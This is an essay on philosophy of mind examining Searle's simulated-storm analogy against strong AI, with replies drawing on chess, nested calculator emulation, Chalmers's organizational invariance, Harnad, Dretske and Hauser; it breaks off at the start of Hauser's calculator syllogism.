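# The chess-playing computer as a reply to Searle's simulated-storm analogy

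## What did Searle's storm analogy say, and what was it meant to show?

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025), who taught at the University of California, Berkeley, used the simulated-storm analogy to argue against the idea that a computer could have a mind just by running the right program. He pointed out that a computer can simulate a rainstorm without getting anyone wet, and asked why anyone would expect a computer that simulates understanding to understand anything. Critics have answered that storms are a poor example, because a computer that simulates adding two numbers does seem to add them, and one that simulates a chess player does seem to play chess. The dispute is over whether thinking is more like rain or more like chess, and the same question comes up for particular mental activities, such as planning.

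### Strong AI and the Chinese room

The analogy appears in Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), which the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed with 27 commentaries and Searle's replies. The paper argues against what Searle named strong AI, the view that running the right program is enough for having a mind, so that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things. Weak AI is the more modest view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, for instance because writing a program forces a psychologist to state a hypothesis exactly. Searle did not object to weak AI, and his argument does not deny that simulated storms are very useful to meteorologists.

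Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, a human reader will say no, even though that isn't in the story. Schank's program could also answer such questions, because it had information about what usually happens in restaurants. According to Searle, supporters of strong AI concluded that the machine understood the story.

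Searle's main argument against them is a thought experiment, the Chinese room. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook. The rules identify Chinese symbols purely by shape and tell him which ones to hand back when others come in. Unknown to him, the people outside call the incoming symbols "questions", the ones he returns "answers", and the rulebook "the program". The rules are so good that his answers match a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, Searle concludes that no computer can understand Chinese just by running it.

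Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics is what the symbols mean. The man in the room has the syntax of Chinese writing but not the semantics. He also lacks what philosophers call intentionality, the property of being about something. A belief that it is raining, for example, is about the weather. The term covers more than intentions in the everyday sense. On Searle's definition, beliefs and desires also have intentionality, but an anxiety with no particular object does not.

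The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the core of Searle's reasoning in three steps. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that gives anything running it an understanding of Chinese. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. Therefore strong AI is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lays out Searle's later version, which argues from axioms: programs are purely syntactic, minds have semantic contents, and syntax alone is neither the same as semantics nor enough to produce it, so programs aren't enough to produce minds. The room is usually taken to support the claim about syntax and semantics.

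Philosophers still disagree about whether the Chinese room argument, which is separate from the storm analogy, succeeds. The best-known objection, the systems reply, grants that the man doesn't understand Chinese but holds that the whole system of man, rulebook, symbols and scratch paper does. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger means. Some critics respond that the memorized program might amount to a second mind in the same head, with knowledge the first can't inspect.

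### Fires, rainstorms, milk and sugar

A simulation here means a process that someone runs so that its states track selected features of another process. A weather program simulates a storm because its numbers rise and fall with the storm's air pressure and wind speed. Searle uses the word "duplication" for producing the real thing again.

Late in his 1980 paper, Searle points out that computers can simulate many things besides mental operations. Nobody supposes that a simulated five-alarm fire will burn down the neighborhood, or that a simulated rainstorm will leave us drenched, so he finds it odd to suppose that a simulation of understanding understands anything. He adds that people often say pain and love would be hard for a computer, but that they are no harder to simulate than anything else. A simulation needs only the right input, the right output and a program that turns one into the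 other. Confusing simulation with duplication, he writes, is "the same mistake, whether it is pain, love, cognition, fires, or rainstorms."

Near the end of the paper, Searle added that no one would expect to get milk by simulating lactation, or sugar by simulating photosynthesis. The fire and rain examples show only that simulated processes lack the usual effects on bystanders, but milk and sugar are products that living things make by particular chemical means. Searle thought intentionality was also a biological phenomenon, and that it probably depends just as heavily on the biochemistry behind it. He allowed that Martians with brains made of different stuff might have minds too, and said that whether they do is an empirical question, like whether something other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis.

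Searle returned to the comparison two years later in "The Myth of the Computer", a review in The New York Review of Books of an anthology by Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett. He adds hurricanes, internal combustion engines and the flow of currency in a depressed economy to the list of things a computer can simulate. His mental example is thirst, which is caused in part by a substance called angiotensin reaching the hypothalamus and making neurons fire. Searle imagines a computer that simulates this sequence and prints out a request for a drink. He then imagines the same program running on a machine built of old beer cans, levers and windmills, in which cans bang together wherever neurons would fire, until a can pops up with "I am thirsty" written on it. Strong AI implies that the cans are thirsty, and Searle expects the reader to find this absurd.

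Dennett had used a simulated storm before Searle did, but to defend simulation against a misplaced objection. Dennett (1981), in *Brainstorms*, an essay collection first published in 1978, discusses a program that takes descriptions of weather conditions and produces descriptions of what a hurricane would do next. Expecting to get wet near it would be like cowering before the word "lion". Someone who objects that nothing painful happens inside a computer simulating pain has misunderstood the purpose of the simulation, since the hurricane program doesn't create low air pressure inside the computer's case either. Both programs apply a theory, and the test of each is whether its descriptions are accurate.

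Dennett then turned to machines that do things instead of describing them, such as Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that pushed blocks around in response to typed commands. The hurricane shows nothing about such machines. A page earlier, Dennett had listed good chess among the things computers could already do, and he did not suggest that the hurricane cast doubt on it. In a footnote, he admitted that the line between doing and describing is not always clear. Terry Winograd's language program of the early 1970s "put" blocks on a table that existed only inside the program, and Dennett left open whether such a program was a doer or a describer.

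### The argument in steps

Searle gives the analogy in a few sentences and a rhetorical question. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. A computer can simulate any process that someone can describe precisely enough as a series of steps. Fires and rainstorms are such processes, and so, let us grant, is understanding.
2. A simulated fire burns nothing, and a simulated rainstorm wets nobody.
3. So the fact that a computer simulates a process does not show that the process is really taking place.
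4. A computer that simulates understanding has only what a computer that simulates rain has, namely input, output and a program in between.
5. So the fact that a computer simulates understanding gives us no reason to think that it understands.

Searle accepted the first step. In his 1990 paper *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he says that a computer can simulate the operations of the brain, and that this follows trivially from Church's thesis (roughly, that a computer can carry out any procedure that someone can spell out exactly). The philosopher Jack Copeland has questioned whether it does follow, since the brain might contain operations that no such procedure captures. The analogy doesn't depend on the answer, because it concerns what would be true if the simulation were possible. Nobody disputes the second step.

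The trouble starts with the fourth. The two computers do have the same general kind of equipment, but it doesn't follow that understanding and rain require the same kind of thing from a machine. Searle anticipated the objection that the brain and the computer both process information while storms don't, and he replied that it uses "information" in two different senses. His examples don't help him much here. Every time he names an effect that a simulation lacks, the effect is physical or chemical: heat, water, milk, sugar, the power to move a car. His 1982 list includes the flow of currency, but he never says what a simulation of it would fail to do. We can't tell from such cases whether a simulation of some other activity could be a real instance of it.

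### Two readings

How much the analogy proves depends on how one takes the third step. On a strong reading, no simulation is ever the thing it simulates. On a weak reading, being a simulation is never enough by itself, and something more has to be true before the simulation counts as the real thing. (These two readings have nothing to do with strong and weak AI.)

Searle's considered position is weaker than some of his phrasing suggests. He writes in The New York Review of Books that the real mistake is to suppose that simulation is duplication, which sounds like the strong reading, that nothing could be both. But in the abstract of the 1980 paper, he claims only that running a program is "never by itself a sufficient condition of intentionality". Asked whether a digital computer could think, Searle replies that of course it could, because human beings can think and there is some level of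 description at which they run programs too. He denies only that anything thinks *solely* because it runs a program. In the 1982 review he concedes that the electrical properties of an actual computer, a PDP-10, might happen to reproduce some of the brain's power to cause mental states, and that nobody could rule this out in advance. A PDP-10 simulating thirst might therefore really be thirsty, but its electricity would be responsible, and beer cans running the same program would not be thirsty.

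The chess reply is a serious threat to the strong reading, which says that no simulation is the thing it simulates. A computer can simulate a chess player by choosing legal moves and making them against an opponent. If that computer is playing chess, then at least one simulation is also the thing it simulates, and the strong reading is false. To defend that reading, Searle would have to deny either that the computer plays chess or that it simulates anything.

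The chess example is compatible with the weak reading of Searle's analogy. If the machine does play chess, the reason is something about chess, perhaps that playing consists only of making suitable moves in the right order. The reason would not be that simulations in general are what they simulate, since a simulated rainstorm is not a rainstorm. Even a simulation of chess need not play chess. For example, a program that draws a tournament's results at random, weighted by the players' ratings, simulates the tournament without making any moves. So anyone who argues from simulated understanding to real understanding still has to explain what understanding consists of.

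Copeland, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, agrees with Searle that it is a mistake to infer that a simulation has a property just because the thing it simulates has it. But he accuses Searle of making the same mistake in reverse. Searle argues that a man who simulates a network of neurons by hand doesn't understand Chinese, and concludes that the network doesn't either. If a simulation can lack a property of the thing it simulates, then the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that the network fails to understand it.

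On the weak reading, the analogy blocks a bad argument for strong AI without showing that strong AI is false. Defenders of strong AI can agree that simulated rain is dry and still say that understanding, unlike rain, consists in running the right program. Hofstadter and Dennett ask in their anthology whether mentality is like milk or like a song, and Searle complains in his review that readers are plainly supposed to answer "song". A song is the same whether it is played on a piano or a guitar. Searle answers "milk", but he needs an argument other than the storm analogy to show that he is right.

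### What the analogy does in the paper

That other argument is the Chinese room, which comes first in the 1980 paper. Before he mentions the rainstorm, Searle presents the room, answers six replies to it, and explains why he thinks the mind is not related to the brain as a program is to hardware. He then imagines a reader asking why so many people have believed the opposite, and says he doesn't really know. Next he offers the storm as a reason why the idea "ought to have seemed suspicious in the first place", and then makes three guesses about the source of the error. One is loose talk of information processing. Another is a leftover behaviorism, which judges minds by their input and output alone. The last is a leftover dualism, which treats the mind as independent of the stuff of the brain. The remark about milk and sugar is part of this last guess.

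In the 1982 review, the storms come before the Chinese room, but each serves the same purpose. After discussing the fires, the engines and the thirsty beer cans, Searle says that he has so far drawn attention to the *implausibility* of strong AI. He then introduces the room to refute it.

Showing that simulated chess is real chess removes one reason for doubting strong AI, but it doesn't answer Searle's Chinese room argument, in which a man hands out Chinese symbols he can't read. Answering that argument takes something like the systems reply. Nor could Searle have used the rainstorm to persuade someone unconvinced by the Chinese room, because that person already thinks understanding differs from rain in the way that matters.

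## Why might simulating a calculation be calculating when simulating a storm makes no rain?

Searle's critics usually grant that simulated rain is dry, but point to arithmetic as a different case. When a computer simulates someone adding 27 and 15, it gets 42, the correct sum. The simulated storm lacks water, but the simulated addition doesn't seem to lack anything. So simulating some activities amounts to doing them, and thinking might be one of those activities. To show that it is, these critics have to explain what sets addition apart from rain, and then show that thinking shares that feature.

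### From fake hurricanes to fake calculations

Hofstadter (1981), in *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*, gives an early version of the reply in a dialogue between three students. They are discussing Turing's proposal to judge whether a machine thinks by whether it can pass for a person in typed conversation. Pat, a biology student, says that such a machine would only be simulating thought. Chris, a physics student, agrees, since physicists simulate atoms and galaxies without confusing the simulations with the real things. Sandy, a philosophy student, mentions Dennett's simulated hurricane, and Chris points out that no 200-mile-an-hour wind tears the computer's memory to bits. Pat insists that "a simulation is a simulation is a simulation". Sandy answers that Pat must then think computers do only fake calculations and that only people do genuine ones.

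Pat admits that computers get the right answers, so their calculations aren't exactly fake, but says they are still just patterns with no understanding in them. Pat also doubts that a cash register calculates when its gears mesh. This is a sensible retreat. Pat gives up the strong reading of Searle's analogy but concedes nothing to Sandy on the subject they were arguing about. If a machine can calculate without understanding, then the fact that it calculates doesn't show that it understands.

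Sandy groups thought with calculation on the grounds that several billion physically different brains all think, so what matters must be the abstract pattern of activity and not the medium. But Sandy has just said much the same about hurricanes. We call many different storms hurricanes because they share a pattern, and a simulation of every atom in one would share all of that abstract structure. By this reasoning the simulation would be a hurricane, yet Sandy has already admitted that calling it one is "pretty silly". Sandy then returns to thought, and still has to explain why sharing a pattern is enough for thought but not for hurricanes.

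Hofstadter's students argue about calculation rather than chess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the chess question to a program Turing described in 1948, which a person could carry out on paper without knowing that the symbols were chess moves. The question is whether a computer running that program would play chess or merely simulate playing it.

Denis (2026) argues in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* that a weather model produces no rainfall and a flight simulator carries no passengers because neither performs the operations that make up the real thing. By contrast, a computer that multiplies performs the operations that make up multiplication, and a chess program performs those that make up chess, since it makes moves within the rules of the game.

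Denis also clears up an ambiguity in the word "simulate", using a distinction by the French philosopher Stéphane Chauvier. In subjective simulation, somebody pretends, as when a healthy person feigns illness. In objective simulation, a device reproduces selected properties of a process, and nobody need be pretending. A schoolboy who scribbles digits to look busy is simulating addition subjectively and isn't adding, but it doesn't follow that a machine simulating addition objectively isn't adding either. People probably find Pat's slogan convincing partly because they hear "simulated" as "sham".

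Denis then extends the list to conversation. A researcher puts a hypothesis to a large language model, the model produces an objection, the researcher disputes it, and the model restates the objection to meet the criticism. Denis says the operations that make up a conversation, such as addressing someone and taking up what they said, really happen here, even if the model is not conscious and understands nothing. A book can also change a reader's mind, but its text stays the same when the reader objects.

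This step is less secure than the examples it starts from. Denis himself raises the objection that people who assert something commit themselves to defending it, whereas a model's promise or apology may commit nobody to anything. He answers that contributions can shape one another even when one party bears no responsibility for what it says, and that this is enough for a real, though lopsided, conversation. Anyone who thinks conversing includes standing by one's words will disagree. People can check a multiplication by looking at the product, but they have no similar way to check which operations make up a conversation.

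### A calculator inside a computer inside a computer

One sum can be followed through several layers of simulation, starting with a pocket calculator that stores each decimal digit as four binary digits. Someone enters 27 + 15. The calculator first adds the units, 7 and 5, and gets 12 (in binary, 0111 plus 0101 is 1100). Since 12 is more than 9, it keeps 2 as the units digit and carries 1. It then adds the tens, 2 and 1, plus the carried 1, and gets 4. The display shows 42.

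Now suppose that a laptop emulates the calculator by running a program that reproduces the calculator's internal states in order. Locations in the laptop's memory stand for the places where the calculator stores its digits. When someone types in the same sum, two of these locations hold 7 and 5. The program adds them, compares the result with 9, writes 2 in the location for the units and 1 in the location for the carry, and goes on to the tens. The laptop may need dozens of its own instructions for each step of the calculator, and its voltages look nothing like the calculator's, but it still displays 42.

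A second computer then emulates the laptop's processor and memory. One region of the second computer's memory stands for the laptop's memory, and that region contains the locations that stand for the calculator's digits. The calculation takes longer again, but those locations still end up holding 4 and 2. A customer checking a bill can use this answer just as she could use the calculator's. If she types 28 instead of 27, the digits change at every level and she gets 43.

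The last detail matters because a film of a calculator can also show 42. A film is a depiction, a picture of the activity that need not contain any of its steps. Nothing in the film turns 27 and 15 into 42, and it would show the same answer whatever the customer typed. The emulated calculator, however deeply nested, goes through the carrying and the adding of the tens, and its answer depends on them. (We needn't say that three separate additions take place. There is one physical process, in the outermost machine, and we can describe it at three levels.)

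A simulated storm can be nested in the same way. A weather program divides the atmosphere into boxes, stores the temperature, pressure and moisture of each one, and calculates what those values will be a few minutes later. If it predicts 12 millimeters of rain for one box, a second computer that emulates the first will also arrive at 12. As with the customer's sum, the arithmetic is real at every level, but nesting the simulation never produces any water.

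An emulated calculator and a simulated storm both preserve numbers and the steps that lead from some numbers to others. Someone who adds 27 and 15 wants a number, so the emulation gives her everything she wanted. A storm is water and moving air, and a simulated rainfall figure of 12 millimeters only describes the water. Even the calculator loses some of its properties, since an emulated one has no weight and can't be carried in a pocket. Asking whether a simulated calculator is a real calculator is therefore a little misleading. It is more useful to ask which of the calculator's properties the simulation has.

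### Chalmers's test

*A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, which the philosopher David Chalmers wrote in 1993 and published almost unchanged in 2012, gives a general answer to that question. Chalmers starts from a system's causal topology, the pattern in which its parts affect one another, regardless of what the parts are made of or how they produce their effects. A property is an organizational invariant if every change that preserves the causal topology also preserves the property.

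The changes Chalmers has in mind include moving, stretching or squashing the system. They also include replacing a small part with another that does the same local job, such as a neuron with a silicon chip. One may also replace the links between parts, as long as the same things still depend on one another, for example by swapping a mechanical connection in a telephone exchange for an electrical one.

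Chalmers holds that a physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. Each formal state corresponds to a type of physical state, and wherever the rules lead from one formal state to another, the first physical state must reliably cause the second. A computation can therefore specify a causal topology, and any machine that implements the computation will have that topology. So a simulation with the same causal topology as its target has all of the target's organizational invariants. Chalmers says that it replicates those properties and merely simulates the target's other properties.

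Most properties can be lost even if a thing's parts keep affecting one another in the same pattern. An airplane moved to the ground can keep that pattern, but it is no longer flying. If we gradually replace a digestive system with pieces of metal that keep the pattern, at some point it stops breaking down food and so stops digesting. A tube of toothpaste is no longer a tube of toothpaste once someone replaces the paste with peanut butter. Being a hurricane also depends on more than the pattern, because wind and air are essential to the notion of a hurricane.

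The table applies the test to six activities.

| Activity | A change that keeps the causal pattern | Does the activity continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 27 and 15 | Put cogs in place of the transistors, or emulate the whole calculator | Yes |
| Sorting a list of numbers | The same | Yes |
| Digesting a meal | Put metal parts in place of the stomach and gut | No, the food stays as it was |
| Flying | Keep the airplane on the ground | No |
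| Walking | Hang the walker above the floor and feed in false signals from the feet | No, the legs move but carry nobody anywhere |
| Pumping blood | Put a computer model in place of the heart | No, the blood stays still |

Sorting belongs in the second row only if the things to be sorted are symbols. A program that puts 42, 15 and 27 in order has sorted them, and so has a program that emulates it. But a simulated coin sorter can work out which tray each coin belongs in while the real coins stay unsorted in a heap. Because "sorting" covers both an activity that passes the test and one that fails it, we can't settle a case by the verb alone.

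An activity can be carried out in different materials and still depend on more than organization. The Stanford Encyclopedia asks whether an artificial heart is a simulation of a heart or a duplicate made of other materials, and whether people with artificial legs really walk. The natural answers are that the heart pumps and the people walk, so neither activity depends on flesh. Yet both fail Chalmers's test, because pumping requires a liquid that moves and walking requires a body that moves from place to place.

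That is a problem for Sandy's argument about brains. Billions of physically different brains can think, which shows that thinking tolerates some physical variety, but so does pumping. Hearts come in many sizes, and some contain no muscle, yet a computer program can't pump blood just by running through the right pattern. To show that thinking is like addition in this respect, Sandy would have to show that the right pattern is enough for thinking.

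Chalmers states several of the test's limits, including that it doesn't cover properties that depend partly on a system's surroundings. For example, someone who knows that it is raining stops knowing it if we move him somewhere it isn't raining, whatever happens in his brain. For such properties, Chalmers claims only that the right organization contributes whatever the brain contributes.

The test also depends on how finely we divide the system into parts. For a mind, Chalmers wants a level of detail fine enough to capture what causes behavior, and he thinks this is probably the level of neurons or something coarser. Many simulations are much cruder. A program that predicts a shopper's answers from a table of past receipts might often print the right total without following any of the steps the shopper uses to add. Chalmers's principle gives no reason to think such a program has any of the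 shopper's properties, since the two don't have the same causal topology.

Most importantly, we can use the test to work out what follows if a property is an organizational invariant, but not to find out which properties are. Chalmers relies on our concept of a hurricane to decide that being a hurricane is not an organizational invariant. He says there is no equally obvious objection to counting having a mind as one. That would be a weak argument by itself, but he offers others.

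### Harnad's furnace

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad has long argued that simulating thinking may not produce thinking, just as simulating a storm produces no rain. His *Minds, Machines and Searle* (1989) tried to identify where Searle and his critics disagree. No refutation of the Chinese room convinced him, though he thought Searle had underestimated some features of computer modeling. He concluded that the central question, how far a purely symbolic model of the mind can go, is empirical, and that the Chinese room argument doesn't apply to models that also include nonsymbolic processes. He is a more cautious opponent than Searle because he doesn't think a thought experiment can settle the limits of symbol manipulation.

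Chalmers names the 1989 paper, along with Searle's, as a source of the objection that a computer model of a mind is just a simulation. Harnad replied at length in *The Causal Topography of Cognition* (2012), writing that a simulated furnace can heat only a simulated house. A computer running a model of the solar system has the causal structure of hardware carrying out an algorithm, and nothing in it orbits or attracts anything. The model mirrors the planets only formally, in that we can systematically interpret its symbols as standing for them. The equation x² + y² = r² captures the structure of a circle in the same way without being round.

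Harnad lists desk calculators among the things that implement numerical algorithms, and he treats computation as the manipulation of symbols by rules that depend on the symbols' shapes. He can therefore accept everything in the nested-calculator example. He first disagrees with Chalmers over the claim that cognition is also an organizational invariant.

Harnad explains why people accept that a simulated mind thinks but never that a simulated planet moves. We can see that nothing moves in a simulated solar system, but only the thinker can observe thinking. A computer that behaves exactly like a person gives no outward sign that anything is missing, so on his account people don't notice their error. This explains how people could be mistaken, but it doesn't show that they are. If the simulated thinker really were thinking, we would be just as unable to observe it.

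The argument that thought is like heat therefore rests on Harnad's other claims. He allows that a synthetic device might think, but suggests that some physical processes, perhaps not biological ones, may be essential in addition to the computation. He also points out that nothing can do everything a person does without sensing and moving, and that sensors and limbs can't consist of computation any more than a stomach can. One might answer that a computer could still do all the thinking between the sensors and the limbs. Harnad finds this about as likely as a heart with a computational core, but he agrees that it is an empirical question.

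Dyer, a defender of strong AI, rejects the arguments of both Searle and Harnad in *Intentionality and Computationalism* (1990) and defends the view that computations can completely describe mind, life and even matter. That view doesn't explain why simulating a calculation is calculating when simulating a storm makes no rain. Harnad also thinks that a computer can model just about any causal system, including a galaxy or a gall bladder, but nobody concludes that a model gall bladder secretes bile. Chalmers makes the same point about digestion. A digesting stomach implements some computation, as every physical system does, but his office computer could implement the same one without digesting anything, so the computation isn't what makes the process digestion.

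### Rain for simulated people

In Hofstadter's dialogue, Sandy gives a bolder reply and denies that the simulated storm is dry. Sandy says that a detailed enough program could include simulated people, and that for them the hurricane would bring real drenching and devastation. On this view, we miss the rain because we look for it in the machine room. To see it, we would need "computational glasses" that showed the structures coded in the computer's memory, where links are breaking and values are changing violently. Chris objects that one could call anything a hurricane by inventing a new kind of devastation for it to cause.

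A programmer can easily make simulated rain affect simulated people in a way that corresponds to how rain affects us. For example, a rule can raise a character's "wetness" number whenever it rains at the character's location, and many video games have such rules. But nobody thinks that the character is wet, or that anything is happening to it beyond a change in a number.

Sandy also claims that the rain is wet *for* someone, because the simulated people experience it. This assumes that simulated people can have experiences, which is what Searle and his critics disagree about, so it can't serve as an argument against him. Even if the claim were true, it would not make the storm wet. A dreamer can really feel soaked while lying in a dry bed. Simulated people with minds would show at most that a computer can contain real experiences of rain.

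When a computer simulates a calculator adding 27 and 15, a customer outside the simulation can read 42 off the screen and check her bill with it. Simulated rain waters only simulated crops, and what a farmer gets from the weather model is a forecast, which, like the sum, is information. A rough practical test for telling the two kinds of case apart is whether the simulation gives people outside it the same thing the original would have given them. The test works well for activities with a product, such as adding and pumping. It is little use for understanding, because a machine that merely produces the right answers in Chinese also gives those answers to people outside.

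### What follows from a simulation and what doesn't

Copeland's criticism of Searle, in which he accused Searle of committing the simulation fallacy in reverse, turns on a simple point of logic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia reports it, Copeland considers the following inference, where P may be any property at all:

X simulates Y, and Y has P. Therefore X has P.

This is invalid. Let X be the weather computer, Y the storm and P the property of being wet. An inference is valid only if its contrapositive is, and the contrapositive here is:

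X simulates Y, and X does not have P. Therefore Y does not have P.

Inferring that the thing simulated has a property because its simulation does must be invalid too. The computer simulating a storm is dry, but the storm is not. Copeland finds this second form of inference in Searle's step from the man who simulates a neural network by hand to the network itself.

Both inferences fail as rules about all properties, but they can succeed for particular ones if we add a premise. Suppose P is an organizational invariant and X and Y have the same causal topology. Then X has P if and only if Y does, and we can argue in either direction. If the calculator adds, we can conclude that a faithful emulation of it adds too. If we found that the emulation didn't add, we could conclude that the calculator didn't either.

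This gives Searle a partial defense against Copeland. Some of Searle's opponents believe that understanding is an organizational invariant, which is the premise his argument was missing. By their own principle, if a system that shares the network's organization doesn't understand Chinese, the network doesn't either. But the whole system, not the man, shares that organization, and Chalmers denies that we should expect to find the understanding in the man. Searle therefore faces the systems reply again.

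Copeland's point applies to Searle's critics at least as much as to Searle. They can't cite the emulated calculator to show that simulated understanding is real understanding, because the inference about the calculator relied on a fact about addition.

### The charge of circularity

Writers who make the reply often say that addition, unlike rain, is an informational activity. They mean that it consists in transforming information correctly, whatever material does it. They then argue that a machine that simulates an informational activity closely enough is performing it, and that understanding is such an activity. They conclude that a machine that simulates understanding closely enough understands.

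The first premise is nearly true by definition. If an activity consists only of the right transformations of information, then whatever carries out those transformations performs the activity. The substantive claim is the second premise, that understanding is such an activity, and this is more or less what strong AI asserts. An argument that assumes it gives Searle no reason to change his mind.

The same complaint has little force against addition, because we have grounds for the label that don't come from a theory of the mind. Long before computers, people added with fingers, pebbles, an abacus, and pencil and paper, and whatever materials they used, they judged the result by whether it was right. They could accept the answer from an abacus without deciding whether minds are programs. Similarly, we check digestion by looking at what has happened to the food. These checks let us say that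 simulated addition is addition and simulated digestion isn't digestion before the argument about computers begins.

Denis argues that a critic who says a language model merely simulates conversation is presupposing that every genuine conversation requires consciousness and lived intentionality, which is what the critic was supposed to prove. He is right that the critic needs an argument for this, but he also needs one for his own account. He characterizes conversation by address, response and the uptake of what others have said, all of which he thinks can occur without a conscious partner, and then concludes that a machine without consciousness can converse.

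Chalmers tries to give independent reasons for classing minds with addition rather than with storms. For conscious experience, he relies on an argument about replacing neurons with chips one by one. For belief, learning and perception, he follows the philosophers David Armstrong and David Lewis, who define such states by the roles they play in causing other states and behavior. If he is right about belief, a system with the same causal organization as a believer also has beliefs, provided it stands in the right relation to its environment. Searle denies that playing such a role is enough for belief, and he can do so while agreeing that the emulated calculator gets 42.

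## Does a pocket calculator really calculate?

The emulated calculator helps Searle's critics only if ordinary calculators calculate. Most people assume they do. The American philosopher Fred Dretske denied it, and some writers say Searle did too, although his remarks about his own adding machine are harder to classify.

### Searle's adding machine

In his 1980 paper, Searle says a system can have a human capacity without intentionality. His example is his desk calculator, which "has calculating capacities, but no intentionality". In the same way, he says, a system could match a Chinese speaker's input and output without understanding Chinese.

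Elsewhere in the paper, Searle says that the adding machine understands nothing. People say that it "knows how" to add and subtract but not divide, and that an automatic door "knows" when to open. Searle regards this as metaphor, and says we naturally attribute our own intentionality to tools because they are extensions of our purposes. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, the aboutness a thing has because people use or interpret it. Original intentionality is the aboutness a state such as a belief has by itself.

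Searle also mentions adding machines when he answers the objection that brains and computers process information while storms don't. His charge that the objection uses "information" in two senses takes the form of a dilemma:

1. Either processing information includes intentionality, so that the symbols mean something to whatever processes them, or it doesn't.
2. If it does, then people process information when they think about a problem in arithmetic, but a programmed computer doesn't. It only manipulates symbols by their form.
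3. If it doesn't, then the computer processes information, but so do adding machines, typewriters, stomachs, thermostats and hurricanes. We can describe each of them as taking something in, transforming it and putting something out, and it is up to us whether to call what goes in and out "information".
4. Either way, the computer and the brain don't share a kind of information processing that storms lack.

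Searle illustrates the second step with a computer that prints "4" when someone types "2 plus 2 equals?". He argues that the computer has no idea that "4" means 4, or that it means anything. The symbol has no meaning to the computer, he adds, so the computer isn't merely missing an extra fact about a symbol it otherwise understands.

The third step needs more argument. An adding machine gives correct sums under one simple way of reading its keys and display, and nobody has found a comparable way of reading a hurricane. Searle can answer that we still supply the reading. But a machine might handle numerals correctly without grasping numbers and still differ from a hurricane in a way that matters to arithmetic, and his two options don't include that possibility.

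The philosopher Larry Hauser says that Searle explicitly denies that calculators add. Hauser makes this claim in Hauser and Rapaport's *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (2005), which prints his 1991 debate in Chicago with the computer scientist William Rapaport. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes weak AI, the side Searle takes, as the view that a computer's seeming calculation is "only as-if calculation".

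The sentence about the desk machine suggests otherwise. Searle offers the machine as an example of a capacity without intentionality, and a machine that only seemed to calculate would be a poor example. Perhaps by "calculating capacities" he means only the capacity to produce right answers, but then he is willing to call that calculating, which is all his critics need. He isn't perfectly consistent, since his list of metaphors includes the remark that an adding machine "is able to" add. On balance, though, the 1980 text supports the view that the machine calculates in a sense that requires no intentionality but doesn't do what people do when they think about a sum.

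Searle drew a similar distinction in 1999, in a reply to the inventor Ray Kurzweil in The New York Review of Books. He wrote that his pocket calculator is better than he is at producing answers to arithmetic problems, but that this doesn't make it equivalent to him in producing the conscious thought processes that go with solving them. He didn't say whether "calculating" means producing the answers or having the thought processes.

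### Dretske's instruments

In *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), Dretske argues that computers don't add. He distinguishes what agents do with instruments from what the instruments do. When someone writes a letter with a pen, the person writes the letter and the pen only leaves ink on paper. Similarly, people add by using computers, while the computers manipulate electrical impulses to which people have assigned numerical meanings. Dretske holds that symbols carry information in the true sense only if they have some relevance for whatever is manipulating them.

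The comparison with a pen suits an abacus better than a calculator. Someone using an abacus moves the beads and does the carrying, so we naturally say that the person calculates, not the beads. A calculator does the carrying itself. Rapaport imagines someone who never learned to add but has instructions for using a calculator. He says this person would be adding by pressing the keys, yet could truthfully claim not to know how to add. On Dretske's view, this person is adding and the machine that carries the 1 isn't. Dretske can accept this, but only by insisting that carrying a 1 isn't part of an addition unless the "1" means something to whatever carries it, so his position depends on his account of meaning.

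Dretske gave that account in "Machines and the Mental", a 1985 address to the American Philosophical Association. As Hauser explains it, computers lack causal connections between their symbols and the things the symbols stand for. The sight or sound of a dog can bring the word "dog" to a person's mind. A computer can store a line of code to the effect that dogs are animals, but no dog played any part in putting it there.

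This lack of original intentionality need not be permanent. According to *Robot Intentionality III*, course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, Dretske granted Searle's point about the Chinese room but thought that original intentionality was neither rare nor special. He thought even a compass from a hardware store has it, because the needle points north whether or not anybody reads it.

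Dretske thought that thinking required more than a connection of this kind. His example in the 1985 address was a police dog that wags its tail when it smells marijuana in a suitcase. Some state of the dog's brain occurs when marijuana is nearby and makes the tail wag, so in one sense that state means that marijuana is present. Dretske still denied that the dog believes there is marijuana in the suitcase. The state causes the wagging, but the fact that it *means* marijuana doesn't explain the wagging. Dretske thought that when a customs officer smells the drug and wags a finger, the meaning itself helps explain the movement.

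Ansgar Beckermann, in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen* (1989), a German reply to the address, argues that meaning doesn't work like that even in people. He imagines a dog, Hasso, whose owner always rings a bell when there is food in the kitchen. Hasso learns to run there when he hears it. Then the owner decides to ring the bell only when it is raining. The bell now means rain, but Hasso still runs to the kitchen. He acts on the meaning he has come to associate with the bell, not the meaning it now has. People are no different, since someone who doesn't know the Finnish for "fire" won't run when a Finn shouts it. Beckermann concludes that Dretske has found no difference in principle between people and dogs.

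If Beckermann is right, Dretske's defenders could still appeal to learning. A child learns to associate "7" with seven things by counting them, whereas a calculator's response to each key is fixed at the factory. That difference is real, but it concerns how the child and the calculator came to respond as they do. It isn't obvious why that history should determine whether the calculator adds when its keys are pressed.

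### Hauser's syllogism

Hauser accepts that calculators calculate and tries to get a mind out of it. He calls his own pocket calculator Cal and argues:

1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
3. So Cal thinks.

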